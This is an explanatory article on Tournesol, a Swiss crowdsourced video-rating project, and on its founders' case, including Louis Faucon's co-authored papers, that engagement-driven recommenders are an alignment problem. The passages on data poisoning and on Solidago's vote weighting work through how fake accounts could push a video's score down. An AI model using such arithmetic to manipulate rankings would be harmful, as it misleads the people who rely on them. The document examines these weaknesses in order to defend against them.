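# Louis Faucon, Tournesol and the case that recommender algorithms are an AI alignment problem

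## What is Tournesol, and what is Louis Faucon's part in it?

Tournesol is a website where visitors pick two YouTube videos and say which should be recommended more widely. The site, run by a Swiss non-profit association of the same name, combines their answers into a public score for each video. The project originated at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a Swiss technical university, where a few researchers had concluded that the algorithms behind YouTube, Facebook and similar platforms were already among the most influential AI systems in the world and were optimising for the wrong goal. Louis Faucon, who did doctoral research on educational technology at EPFL, co-authored papers in which the group made this argument and described the site.

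*Tournesol*, the project's white paper (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021), describes how visitors compare two videos by moving a slider. A 0 means the left-hand video is far better, a 100 means the right-hand one is, and a 50 means the two deserve about the same score. The answer therefore records both the direction and the strength of a preference. By default, visitors are asked only one question, which of the two videos "should be largely recommended". The authors thought this was the question that ultimately matters to anyone building a recommendation algorithm, and they feared that a longer list would overwhelm newcomers.

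In 2021, volunteers could also compare the same two videos on nine further criteria. Four concerned the content: whether it was reliable, important, clear, or easy for a layman to follow. The other five had more to do with the audience: whether a video provoked thought, encouraged better habits, entertained, appealed to minority groups, or risked backfiring when viewers misunderstood it. Volunteers could skip any of these, attach a confidence from 0 to 3 to each answer, and keep their ratings of a video private, though these still counted towards its public score. The project's wiki defined every criterion in detail, but the authors did not expect most people to read the definitions, and they warned researchers that volunteers would probably judge by whatever a criterion's name suggested to them.

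People who never vote can still browse the highest-scoring videos and set their own weights for the criteria, so someone who wants light entertainment gets a different list from someone who wants reliable science. A browser extension places Tournesol's recommendations on YouTube's home page and works without an account. In the extension's Firefox listing, Tournesol describes itself as "a participatory research project about the ethics of algorithms and recommender systems".

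### Recommenders, engagement and alignment

A recommender, or recommendation algorithm, is the software that chooses which content a platform shows to each user. According to *Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health* (Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi, 2020), it scans what people have published on the platform and what users have been doing there, then orders each user's news feed and suggests videos, accounts and groups. Outsiders find recommenders hard to study because the results differ from one user to the next. In January 2018, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, reported that recommendations accounted for 70% of views on the site.

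Engagement is the user activity that a platform can measure, such as clicks, watch time and comments. Platforms funded by advertising have a reason to want more of it, since users who stay longer see more advertisements. Lecourrier.vn's French-language explainer *Ce qu’il faut savoir sur les algorithmes derrière les réseaux sociaux* (2026) describes the algorithms that personalise content and encourage people to spend more time online as central to the networks' business method. A recommender that aims only at watch time will favour a video that holds a viewer for twenty minutes without answering their question over one that answers it in two.

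In AI research, alignment means making an AI system's objective safe and desirable for the people the system affects. The objective is a quantity that engineers choose and the system learns to maximize. Hoang and colleagues define the alignment problem this way in their white paper, and add that the objective is the main way to make most large-scale systems, including recommenders, beneficial. For the term, they cite Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who worried mainly about future machines more capable than people. Others had already applied it to software that picks videos. The white paper's reference list includes Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019, and a 2020 workshop paper on the same subject by Jonathan Stray, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The Lausanne group added a working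 site that collects the human judgements an aligned recommender would need.

### How the project began, and who pays for it

Lê Nguyên Hoang has been the project's public face from the start. According to his Polytechnique Insights biography, *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, he earned a doctorate at Polytechnique Montréal, worked on AI security at MIT and EPFL, and runs Science4All, a YouTube channel with more than 220,000 subscribers. He told VentureBeat, in *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, that the project grew out of five years of discussions with EPFL colleagues about the safety and ethics of large-scale algorithms, and out of his own alarm, as a science YouTuber, at recommendation algorithms and troll campaigns. He and "a few friends" then spent a year building the platform in their spare time. In April 2021 they created the Tournesol Association to support it.

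Some of those discussions had been published by then. In 2019 Hoang and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, whose EPFL doctoral thesis dealt with robust machine learning, published *Le fabuleux chantier*, a book about making AI "robustly beneficial". The project's public repository opened on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 23 March 2021, according to RepositoryStats' *tournesol-app / tournesol*. By 27 May the platform had enough users for the white paper to include statistics about them.

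It is less clear who founded the association. VentureBeat called Hoang a co-founder and named no others. The white paper lists sixteen authors without identifying any as founders. Fifteen gave the Tournesol Association as an affiliation, and six of those also gave EPFL. Others were affiliated with the École Polytechnique in France, where El-Mhamdi had moved, and with institutions in Paris, Lyon and Morocco. Hoang has held the title of president and, in 2026, signed an article as executive director.

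The association makes most of its work public. Anyone can read the code, follow nearly all the discussion of faults and new features, and download the ratings that volunteers have chosen to make public. A Creative Commons licence lets others reuse those ratings if they credit the source, though the authors ask them not to do so for targeted advertising.

Much of the work on Tournesol has been unpaid. In 2021 the association was looking for money to hire developers, and the white paper thanked volunteers for supplying code and ratings. VentureBeat reported that EPFL had also contributed code. So did two technology start-ups, PolyConseil and Kleis, through their Tech for Good programme. The project also asks the public for donations, and Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists a PayPal address and a donation page on Tournesol's site. But Hoang told VentureBeat that the main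 limitation "by far" was a lack of data, because too few people were reviewing videos for the scores to be robust.

### Size and activity

The most complete user count comes from the 2024 version of the project's main technical paper, *Tournesol* (2022), which first appeared in October 2022. That version presents the scoring method Solidago and reports more than 10,000 active users and 190,000 comparisons. Evidence from the code and browser extension in 2025 and 2026 suggests that Tournesol is a small project that its members still maintain.

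In February 2025 the main repository held 1,616 recorded changes, the latest four days old, according to RepositoryStats. Development of the browser extension continued into 2026. Chromeboard's *Tournesol Extension*, an entry in an independent catalogue, lists more than 4,000 Chrome users and a version dated 3 February 2026. The Firefox version had 1,796 users in November 2025, and Tournesol's listing showed 1,707 the following May. The developers released a Firefox update on 7 May 2026.

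These numbers reflect how many people use Tournesol more than how many compare videos on it. Somebody can install the extension and look at the recommendations without ever comparing videos, and a regular contributor doesn't need the extension. Even the count of active users should be read with care, because when Hoang and colleagues looked at the contributions in 2021, a few people had supplied most of the ratings and the majority had supplied very few. They also expected young, male, technology-minded people to be over-represented, as in many online volunteer projects, and were looking for ways to correct for it. The small number of ratings from most users helps explain Hoang's complaint about missing data, since ten thousand people who compare a handful of videos each can cover very little of YouTube.

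### Faucon's record

Faucon came to Tournesol from research on education. AMLD's *Louis Faucon*, a speaker page from the Applied Machine Learning Days conference, describes him as a doctoral student supervised by Pierre Dillenbourg in CHILI, an EPFL laboratory for computer-human interaction in learning and instruction. He studied learning analytics, the use of data about how students work, and in particular learning environments that adapt to the student and improve themselves. Like a recommender, such software may have to decide what to show a person next, but its designers want the person to learn something. This similarity may have drawn Faucon to YouTube, but that is a guess. He has since left the university, according to EPFL's *Louis Pierre Faucon*, a directory entry that also lists publications with Dillenbourg.

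Faucon's documented role in the project is as an author. He is the second of three authors on the public health paper, where he gave EPFL as his affiliation. The journal dates that issue 2020, but the white paper's reference list gives 2021. He is also the second of sixteen authors on the white paper, where his only affiliation is the Tournesol Association, and he co-authored the 2024 paper on Solidago under the same affiliation.

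Author order is only weak evidence of how much of the work Faucon did. The three names on the public health paper are in reverse alphabetical order, and those on the Solidago paper are alphabetical after Hoang's, so his place on either doesn't indicate his share. The sixteen names on the white paper are not in alphabetical order, and his second place suggests that he did more than most of the others, although the authors do not say who did what.

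Faucon has not been confirmed as a co-founder of Tournesol. Hoang is called a co-founder in several biographies, but Faucon is not called one in the white paper or in VentureBeat's report. He probably had an early role, since he was writing with Hoang and El-Mhamdi before the association existed and had joined it by the time of the white paper, within months of the association's creation. He does not seem to have published any talk, post or code about Tournesol under his name alone.

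His views on recommenders are therefore known only through joint work. In the public health paper, he, Hoang and El-Mhamdi argued that recommenders already in use matter far more to public health than the AI tools for drug discovery or personalised medicine that dominate public discussion. They called on public and private institutions to say so openly. In the white paper, Faucon and a larger group made the broader claim that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on data that nobody controls. They therefore proposed a large and secure collection of human judgements.

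Faucon helped to apply ideas from three works that other people wrote, all of which the white paper cites. Hoang and El-Mhamdi wrote the 2019 book and a 2021 paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it hard. Sadegh Farhadkhani, Rachid Guerraoui and Hoang developed the mathematical framework behind the platform's first scoring algorithm.

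Most of the statements that reach the press are Hoang's. Hoang told VentureBeat that recommenders favour "sensationalist, divisive, and angering content" even when no one is manipulating them, and hoped that they might one day become an ally of world peace. Hoang also gave a talk on whether Tournesol was a solution to AI ethics, which the SICT Doctoral School announced in *Lê Nguyên Hoang*.

Hoang's tone has hardened since the joint papers. In their 2020 public health paper, he, Faucon and a third co-author emphasized the good that recommenders could do, and regretted that *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary, had barely suggested it. In 2026, after the European Commission had issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's addictive design, Hoang wrote *The addictive design of social media under fire from regulators*, which Faucon did not sign. In it he described a "mountain of incriminating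 evidence" against the technology giants, and called for heavy investment in European alternatives, including Tournesol, and for a "radically more accusatory tone".

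## Why do its founders call recommendation an alignment problem?

The argument has four premises. First, recommenders steer what billions of people see. Second, they optimise engagement, which is only a stand-in for what people value. Third, what people see changes what they think and do. Fourth, recommenders learn from data that anyone can falsify, so somebody must build a trustworthy collection of human judgements before anyone can align them. If all four hold, alignment is a present problem as well as a worry about future machines.

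The public health paper deals mostly with influence, and the white paper mostly with data. The mathematics of Goodhart's law comes from a separate paper that Faucon did not co-write.

### What billions of people see

The founders rely on Neal Mohan's figure that 70% of YouTube views come from recommendations, which is weaker evidence than it looks. It is the company's own claim, the white paper misdates it to 2019, and YouTube does not seem to have published a newer one. The figure also includes views that would have happened anyway. Someone who clicks on a favourite channel's latest video on the home page might otherwise have searched for it.

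Experiments give better evidence. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that worked like YouTube and offered people four political videos to choose from after each one they watched. Some participants got two from each side of the issue. Others got three from the side they had just watched and one from the other. The slanted menu raised the liberal share of the videos liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. Random clicking would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so the menu clearly mattered. But under both menus people also picked their own side more often than chance would predict, which suggests that their own tastes mattered too.

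In the white paper, Faucon and his co-authors conclude from this influence that platforms have taken over work that societies used to leave to journalists, teachers and public health officials. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, platforms had to decide what counted as medical misinformation, often months before the World Health Organization did.

### Engagement and Goodhart's law

Suppose a platform has 1,000 videos, whose value to viewers is spread evenly between 0 and 100, with an average of 50. For 990 of them, engagement equals value. The other ten have the same average value, but their sensational titles add 100 points of engagement. Across all 1,000, engagement and value have a correlation of about 0.95, which looks reassuring. If the platform recommends the 200 videos with the most engagement, their average value is about 88. If it recommends only the top 20, the average drops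 to 75. The top ten are all sensational, and their average value is 50, the same as for videos picked at random. If the sensational videos were also worse than most, recommending only those ten would serve viewers worse than picking at random.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when to expect it. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. They then keep only the fraction α of options with the highest M, and ask whether M and G are still correlated within that fraction as α shrinks. They call it the weak Goodhart's law if the correlation falls to zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and the strong Goodhart's law if the correlation turns negative, which makes further optimisation harmful.

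They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. With a normal distribution (a bell curve), large ones are so rare that the correlation fades extremely slowly. A power law makes extreme values far more common. If the discrepancy follows a power law and the goal has an upper limit, the expected value of the goal first rises and then falls back to where it would have been with no optimisation, as in the example above. But if the goal has more extreme values than the discrepancy, the measure remains an excellent guide. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a worst case in which the discrepancy averages zero, yet pursuing M eventually makes G infinitely bad.

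These cases differ greatly in how selective a platform can safely be. If the discrepancies follow a power law, trouble can start once the selected share α falls to about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, a platform should select at least the top 49%. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. A recommender that picks a handful of videos from a vast catalogue is far more selective than that. If the discrepancies are normally distributed, the paper's approximation implies that a correlation of 0.99 would still be high enough to pick the best one in about 50 billion.

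Nobody seems to have measured which case describes YouTube. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect it is the dangerous one, because a recommender changes the people it serves, and feedback loops of this sort can produce power laws. They illustrate this with a simulated user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever the algorithm has already shown them. The test for choosing an algorithm accurately reflects what the user originally likes but underestimates the drift. Among 100,000 randomly drawn algorithms, test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm with the highest test score had a true score of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm.

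El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that this simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems. But it does expose a weakness in the common practice of testing an algorithm on a fixed set of past data, which cannot show how users will change once the algorithm is running.

Later work made the law look less uniform. The theorems mostly assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, which is doubtful for clickbait. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the distributions are normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, they found a "benign" case in which the correlation still vanishes but the goal keeps improving. When the discrepancy follows a power law and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest, they found that optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. They called for studies of how common extreme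 discrepancies are in real applications, which is the evidence this premise most needs.

Audits of real recommenders offer an indirect check on the premise. In *8% - 10% of algorithmic recommendations are ‘bad’, but…*, Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023) combined 151 audits of YouTube, Google Search, TikTok and other services. Roughly 8% to 10% of recommendations were potentially harmful, for example because they contained misinformation or extremist material. In the 62 audits that allowed the calculation, about a quarter of recommendations actively protected users. The harmful share is similar to the rate of defects that American food regulators tolerate and monitor. These results suggest that most recommendations are not harmful, but they don't refute the premise, since the relevant comparison is with what the same platforms would recommend if they optimised something better.

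### Does exposure change people?

In the public health paper, Hoang and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users as evidence that a "tiny modification" of a news feed can change behaviour within a week. The experiment is best known for a dispute about consent. Facebook relied on its general data policy, and PNAS, the journal that published the study, warned that this may have fallen short of the principles of informed consent (Verma, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, 2014).

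Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock designed the experiment, which ran in January 2012. For one group of users, each post containing a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of the feed on a given viewing. For another group, the same applied to posts containing a negative word. Control groups lost a comparable share of posts at random. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was a fiftieth of a standard deviation.

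Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi describe the experiment as "simply removing 10% of negative posts", but for many users Facebook hid a much larger share. The experiment therefore shows a smaller response to a bigger intervention than their summary suggests. It also measured the words people typed, which may not reflect how they felt.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is better but mixed. Liu and colleagues ran experiments on a YouTube-like site with 8,883 people, covering gun control and the minimum wage. Participants in the three main experiments spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. Slanted recommendations changed what they watched but hardly changed their opinions, even though the experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions were in one minimum-wage experiment, where some conservatives and moderates moved 0.03 and 0.05 points to the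 right. Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from years of viewing, effects on a few vulnerable people, or effects of YouTube's algorithm before its 2019 changes.

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find an effect on feelings. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which Science published the following year, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. For a week, a browser extension moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those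 who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder.

Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility, but the uncertainty range for the warming effect is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so it could be close to zero. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling and had disappeared by the final survey. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also cautioned against generalising from a heated election and from users whose feeds were already full of politics.

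The strongest support for the founders comes from a longer experiment on X. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) compared the platform's algorithmic feed with a chronological one. According to the Queensland University of Technology (QUT), 4,965 active American users took part for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved users' policy priorities 4.7 percentage points in a conservative direction, while switching it off had no comparable effect. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, from the University of St.Gallen, attributes this to the algorithm leading people to follow right-wing activists, whom they continued to follow after it was switched off. A recommender's influence can thus continue after people stop using it. But the algorithm did not detectably change which party people identified with or how they felt about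 the other side.

Together, the experiments support a modest version of the premise. Feeds can shift some attitudes, usually slightly, and the effect depends on the content and the length of exposure. The founders have two replies to these small effects. First, Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi cite research at Google in which users took weeks or months to react to changes in advertising, so a short experiment could miss a slow effect. Second, they argue that a 1% change across billions of people has a huge impact. This second argument is reasonable for vaccination or a close election, where small shifts add up, but it does not show that recommenders transform the outlook of a typical user.

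### Public health and mute news

The public health paper is mostly about how the same influence could do good. It argues that information and habits are among the best treatments available for obesity, COVID-19 and mental illness. Yet health campaigns tend to broadcast one message to everybody. In one experiment the paper cites, 65% of teenagers chose a healthy snack after reading about the social risks of obesity, compared with 55% of those who had read about the health risks. Recommenders already specialise in matching content to people, so the paper calls for health agencies to work with platforms, test different messages and gradually show more people the ones that work.

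The paper also warns against expecting too much. In one trial, French television spots urging people to eat five portions of fruit and vegetables a day seem to have made teenagers' food choices worse. Even if a brochure changes which snack people choose, that doesn't show it would make a population healthier. The evidence on exposure is a reason to temper hopes as well as fears. If feeds change people only slightly, a well-designed feed will improve their health only slightly, though slight improvements across billions of people could still save many lives.

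The white paper lists "mute news" among the harms of current algorithms. This is important information that fails to reach people because there is so much other material. Hoang (2020), in *Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms*, gives an example from the start of the pandemic. In March 2020, 39 French science YouTubers, including Hoang, released a joint video urging social distancing. It received half a million views. Hoang estimated that it saved around ten lives and that ten million views might have saved hundreds, but warned readers to take the calculation "with a huge grain of salt".

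The point about moderation matters more than the estimate. Platforms mostly respond to criticism by removing harmful videos, but that doesn't bring good videos to people who have never heard of them. Hoang thinks YouTube already has plenty of good science but doesn't promote it enough. Promotion requires someone to judge what is important, which is harder to agree on than what is false.

### Data that anyone can falsify

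A recommender learns what to promote from what users do. Someone who controls thousands of accounts can use them to watch, like and share their own videos until the algorithm treats those videos as popular. Feeding a learning system false or manipulative data to change its behaviour is called data poisoning. In the white paper *Tournesol*, Faucon and his co-authors point out that Facebook had to remove about six billion fake accounts in a single year. Because of this risk, they refuse to trust any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data.

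Better algorithms can help only up to a point. Researchers, including several who co-wrote the white paper, have developed learning methods that tolerate a minority of malicious sources. No method can cope with a malicious majority, because the algorithm then has no way to distinguish honest sources from malicious ones. The white paper concludes that safety has to begin with the data, and therefore proposes collecting human judgements first.

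The threat is real, but the conclusion is too strong. Trust comes in degrees, and the billions of deleted accounts are evidence that platforms defend themselves as well as that they are attacked. The white paper does not estimate how much poisoning changes what ordinary users see. The same attackers could also target Tournesol's database of judgements, so Tournesol needs its own defences against fake accounts.

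Even if every click on YouTube came from a real person, the recommender would still be optimising clicks. The case for collecting judgements is therefore stronger when it rests on Goodhart's law than on poisoning, because a platform that wants to stop optimising engagement needs something else to optimise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also raise the possibility that an attacker could make optimisation more harmful by inserting data designed to create extreme discrepancies. Even a good database would leave work to do, since it is "unclear so far", according to the white paper, how best to use Tournesol's data for alignment.

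### Aligned with whom?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still reject the word "alignment", because a recommender that keeps people watching advertisements is doing what its owner wants. On this view the fault lies with the company's incentives, which research on objectives will not change. Machidon (2025) similarly argues in *Beyond Algorethics* that ethical design is necessary but inadequate because platforms put engagement before well-being, and cites internal TikTok documents according to which reducing compulsive use was "not a priority for any other team". El-Mhamdi and Hoang write in a footnote to their Goodhart paper that the paper stalled while one of them worked at Google because it mentioned YouTube, although some of the company's main reviewers would have accepted the passage if it had named only other platforms.

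The founders concede much of this. In the public health paper, Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi expect their proposals to clash with companies' short-term priorities, and they look to social pressure and the threat of regulation to change that. But incentives are only part of the problem. Even if a regulator forbade YouTube to maximise watch time, its engineers would have to choose another objective, and a poor choice would run into Goodhart's law again. Hoang argues that it is difficult to press companies to promote good content while nobody can reliably identify it at scale.

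A company's owners may value engagement only as a proxy for long-term profit, and a platform that exhausts or disgusts its users may eventually lose them. Some improvements may also cost the company little money. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down the feed, they found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they reposted and liked posts, though a larger study might have found a small drop. If that result holds up, profit alone doesn't explain why platforms don't demote such posts.

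The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. The founders judge alignment by how well a system serves the people it affects, including society at large, so they can call a recommender misaligned even if it serves its owner perfectly. Someone who uses "aligned" to mean "does what its operator intends" would call the same recommender aligned. The founders' definition has the advantage of taking the public into account, but it also makes the problem much larger, because people want different things.

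A single user can also have conflicting wants. Someone may click on a fifth celebrity video at midnight and wish, then or the next morning, that they had wanted to go to bed instead. The founders distinguish this impulsive preference from a volition, which is what someone would want to want after thinking about it. Engagement measures clicks, but they think an aligned recommender should serve volitions. This also gives them an answer to the claim that platforms only give people what they choose. If earlier recommendations have shaped those choices, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation, the choices are a poor guide to what the person originally wanted.

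Nobody can observe a volition directly, so an algorithm that overrides people's clicks to serve their volitions could easily end up imposing its designers' tastes. The white paper proposed asking people for considered judgements and recording how long they took to answer and how they moved the slider, in the hope of learning which answers came from reflection. In 2021 this was a research plan with no results. People who have reflected carefully also still disagree about what others should watch. Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi expected even experts to disagree, and proposed settling such disagreements by voting, under rules that would make honesty each voter's best strategy.

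## How would a community decide what algorithms promote?

A platform that stopped optimizing for engagement would still have to choose what to promote, and Tournesol's founders think companies shouldn't make that choice alone. In the white paper, *Tournesol*, Faucon and his co-authors write that platforms have taken over the work of lawmakers, as well as that of journalists, teachers and health officials, and call all these groups "intermediate bodies". Twitter, Facebook and YouTube barred Donald Trump, then US president, after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 without waiting for a court to decide whether he had incited it.

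The authors want to give the intermediate bodies better algorithms rather than remove algorithms from the process, because they think social media requires billions of decisions a minute, which no team of editors could make. They point out that the word "algorithm" comes from the name of al-Khwarizmi, a ninth-century scholar whose algebra helped lawyers settle inheritance cases by steps that others could repeat and correct.

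Hoang has since brought the argument to a wider French readership in *La dictature des algorithmes* (2024), which he wrote with Fourquet and without Faucon. According to the publisher, the book warns that recommenders controlled by multinationals or authoritarian states have seriously weakened democracy and human rights, and argues for more democratic algorithms.

Hoang told VentureBeat that "whether we use social media or not, we all have a stake" in what recommenders distribute. Someone who has never opened YouTube can still catch measles from a neighbour who learned there to distrust vaccines. This is a good reason to give the public a say in what gets promoted, rather than leave the choice to each user. But a regulator answerable to parliament, or a panel of citizens drawn by lot, would have a better claim to represent the public than volunteers voting on a website. Tournesol's advantage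 is that it can score thousands of individual videos.

### Why compare videos instead of giving stars?

Suppose a strict reviewer gives two videos two and three stars, and a generous reviewer gives the same videos four and five. They agree about which video is better, but their stars suggest they disagree about both. According to the white paper, an excellent mathematics video reviewed mainly by rigorous people could end up with a lower reliability score than a sloppy video on a topic with easygoing reviewers, and people would probably overuse the ends of a star scale. If Tournesol instead asks which of the two videos should be recommended more widely, both reviewers give the same answer.

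Comparisons reveal only relative quality, so if nobody has compared a cooking video with a physics video, directly or through a chain of other videos, the two can't be placed on one scale. In 2021 Tournesol had a dense core of videos that people had often compared with one another, and many others with only weak links to the rest.

Comparisons also don't remove differences in how people use the slider. The white paper shows the answers of two contributors who had judged similar videos. One kept the slider close to the middle, while the other, whose username matched Hoang's YouTube channel, often pushed it towards the ends. A scoring method has to distinguish these differences in style from disagreement about the videos.

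### Solidago's six steps

In their 2024 paper, Faucon and his co-authors described Solidago, which replaced Tournesol's original scoring algorithm. It first estimates how likely each account is to belong to a real person with no other account. Users gain trust by confirming an email address at a domain where an attacker would struggle to create many accounts. In 2021 the trusted domains included those of EPFL, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders. They excluded Gmail and personal domains, where the owner or a hacker could create as many addresses as they liked. Users can also vouch for one another, which passes on part of their trust. The amount shrinks with each link in a chain of vouches, and fake accounts gain no trust by vouching for one another unless a trusted user vouches for one of them.

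Tournesol then turns each user's trust into a voting right, the weight of that user's judgement of one video. A fully trusted user gets one vote. Untrusted users together receive only a small allowance of extra votes, which grows with the number of trusted people who have judged that video. Private judgements count half as much as public ones.

Solidago then converts each person's comparisons into personal scores, using a generalised form of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to infer strength from contests between pairs. In the original model, a video that scores one point higher than another is e (about 2.7) times as likely to win the comparison as to lose it. This model handles wins and losses but not answers on a slider. In the 2021 version, leaving the slider in the middle had the same effect as not answering, even though the person had rated the two videos equally good.

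In the generalised model, an answer near the middle of the slider is evidence that the two videos' scores are close. If the slider runs from −1 to 1 and one video scores d points higher than the other, the expected answer is coth(d) − 1/d. This is about 0.31 for a lead of one point, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. An answer near the end of the slider therefore implies a much larger gap than one halfway between the middle and the end.

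The fourth step puts everyone's scores on a common scale. Solidago stretches or shifts each person's scores, using videos that several people have judged as reference points. This corrects for some people using the slider cautiously and others using its extremes. It also helps when someone compares only excellent videos, because some of those videos must lose and would otherwise look mediocre. The method limits how much any one user can influence the scale.

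Solidago then combines the personal scores into one score per video. As the number of contributors grew, the 2021 algorithm's score tended towards the median, with half the voting weight on either side. Solidago instead uses roughly the point with a fifth of the weight below it. If 70% of the weight belongs to people who love a video and 30% to people who detest it, the median is high but Solidago's score is low. This rule is meant to favour videos that nearly everyone accepts. Solidago also smooths the result, which keeps the score of a video with few votes near neutral and limits how far one vote can move it.

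The last step converts the result to a number between −100 and 100 for display. *Tournesol (English)*, a forum that relays the site's English-language recommendations, listed one video with a score of 33, based on 51 comparisons by 12 contributors.

### Ten trusted users and a hundred fakes

Suppose ten fully trusted users publicly rate a video, and an attacker adds public ratings from 100 untrusted fake accounts. Untrusted users can share at most two votes plus a tenth of a vote for each trusted user, or 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3. Each fake account therefore gets 0.03 of a vote, and the attacker controls 3 of the 13 votes, or about 23%. Adding more fake accounts wouldn't help, because even 10,000 of them would still share three votes.

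If the attacker wants to promote the video, the attack mostly fails. A fifth of 13 votes is 2.6, so even if every fake rates the video above all the trusted users, the score is still the third-lowest trusted user's rating. To push the score above every trusted rating, the fakes would need more than 80% of the weight.

But the fake accounts have enough weight to hold a video down. If they all put it at the bottom, the lowest 2.6 votes are theirs, and without smoothing they would set the score whatever the ten trusted users thought. The fakes' share drops below a fifth only when at least 14 trusted people have rated the video, and many videos have fewer raters than that. Two other videos on the English-language forum had seven and eight contributors. Smoothing weakens the attack, but it also makes it harder for a good video with few raters to stand out.

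The same arithmetic applies to real people, so anyone who can organise a little over a fifth of the voting weight can keep a video's score low. This helps against propaganda, but it could also suppress accurate videos about vaccines or climate change. A rule that rewards consensus will tend to favour videos nobody objects to, yet the founders also want to promote mute news, some of which a determined minority will dislike.

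### How well has it worked?

The 2024 paper includes simulations, repeated with 100 random seeds so that chance in a single run couldn't decide the outcome. Simulations are useful here because the programmers know each simulated user's true preferences and can compare the final scores with them. But the programmers have to assume how people judge videos and how attackers behave, so good results show only that the method works if those assumptions hold.

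Tournesol itself provides a test on real data. By September 2024, the site had 190,000 comparisons covering 35,000 videos. The average user had made about 19 comparisons, and the average video had appeared in about 11. Since a few contributors make most of the comparisons, a typical video had probably appeared in fewer. The deployment shows that Solidago can run on the messy data of a real community. It doesn't show whether the scores are good, because the authors had not systematically collected feedback from users. An experiment in which some people followed Tournesol's recommendations and others followed YouTube's would be the most useful test for a project that hopes to improve what people watch, but the authors had not run one.

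### Who would be deciding?

Using email domains to establish trust favors people at universities and other established institutions. The white paper acknowledges that the rule excludes most potential contributors and still can't guarantee that no accounts are fake. Solidago improves on this with vouching and the shared allowance. Even so, in the example above, an honest newcomer with a Gmail address and no vouches would get about 0.03 of a vote, the same as each fake account.

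People also choose whether to take part. VentureBeat raised the concern that people with a cause to promote would be the most eager to sign up, while others would never hear of the site or lack the means to use it. As a result, the membership is probably young, male and technical, as the white paper predicted, and it also seems to be largely French. There is no direct count of users by country, but Hoang promoted the project as a French-language YouTuber, and in one week its contributors compared only 15 new English-language videos, according to *Tournesol (English)*.

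Tournesol's main reply is that it can adjust the weights. The project has considered giving more votes to people from under-represented groups, using demographic details that contributors supply themselves. This could help if a group has some members on the site, but it can't recover the opinions of people who never joined. The adjustment would also give attackers a reason to lie about who they are.

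They have also looked into giving experts extra votes, especially on technical subjects where misconceptions are common. An early forum post, *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, described the project as a database of judgements "by experts". An immunologist's opinion should probably count for more than a programmer's on whether a video about vaccine safety is accurate. But the main question on Tournesol is whether a video deserves wide recommendation, which depends on values as well as facts. Giving immunologists extra votes on that question would be much harder to defend as democratic. The site already has separate criteria for reliability and importance, so it could limit experts' extra votes to reliability.

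Another worry about crowds is that people copy each other. VentureBeat cited research on Reddit, a discussion site where users vote on posts, in which a single extra vote for a comment could lead to many more. Tournesol reduces this risk by hiding other people's votes while someone compares two videos. But its browser extension also displays public scores on YouTube's video pages, so some contributors will know a video's score before they judge it.

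Hoang accepts that crowds are biased but still considers them a sensible replacement for a system built to sell advertising. That is fair, because YouTube's current recommender doesn't represent the public either. The white paper also cites a 2019 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, in which people who had helped design an algorithm told interviewers that the process had improved their ethical judgement and increased their trust in the system. This is encouraging, but people's trust in a system they helped build is weak evidence that outsiders should trust it.

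### From a score to an objective

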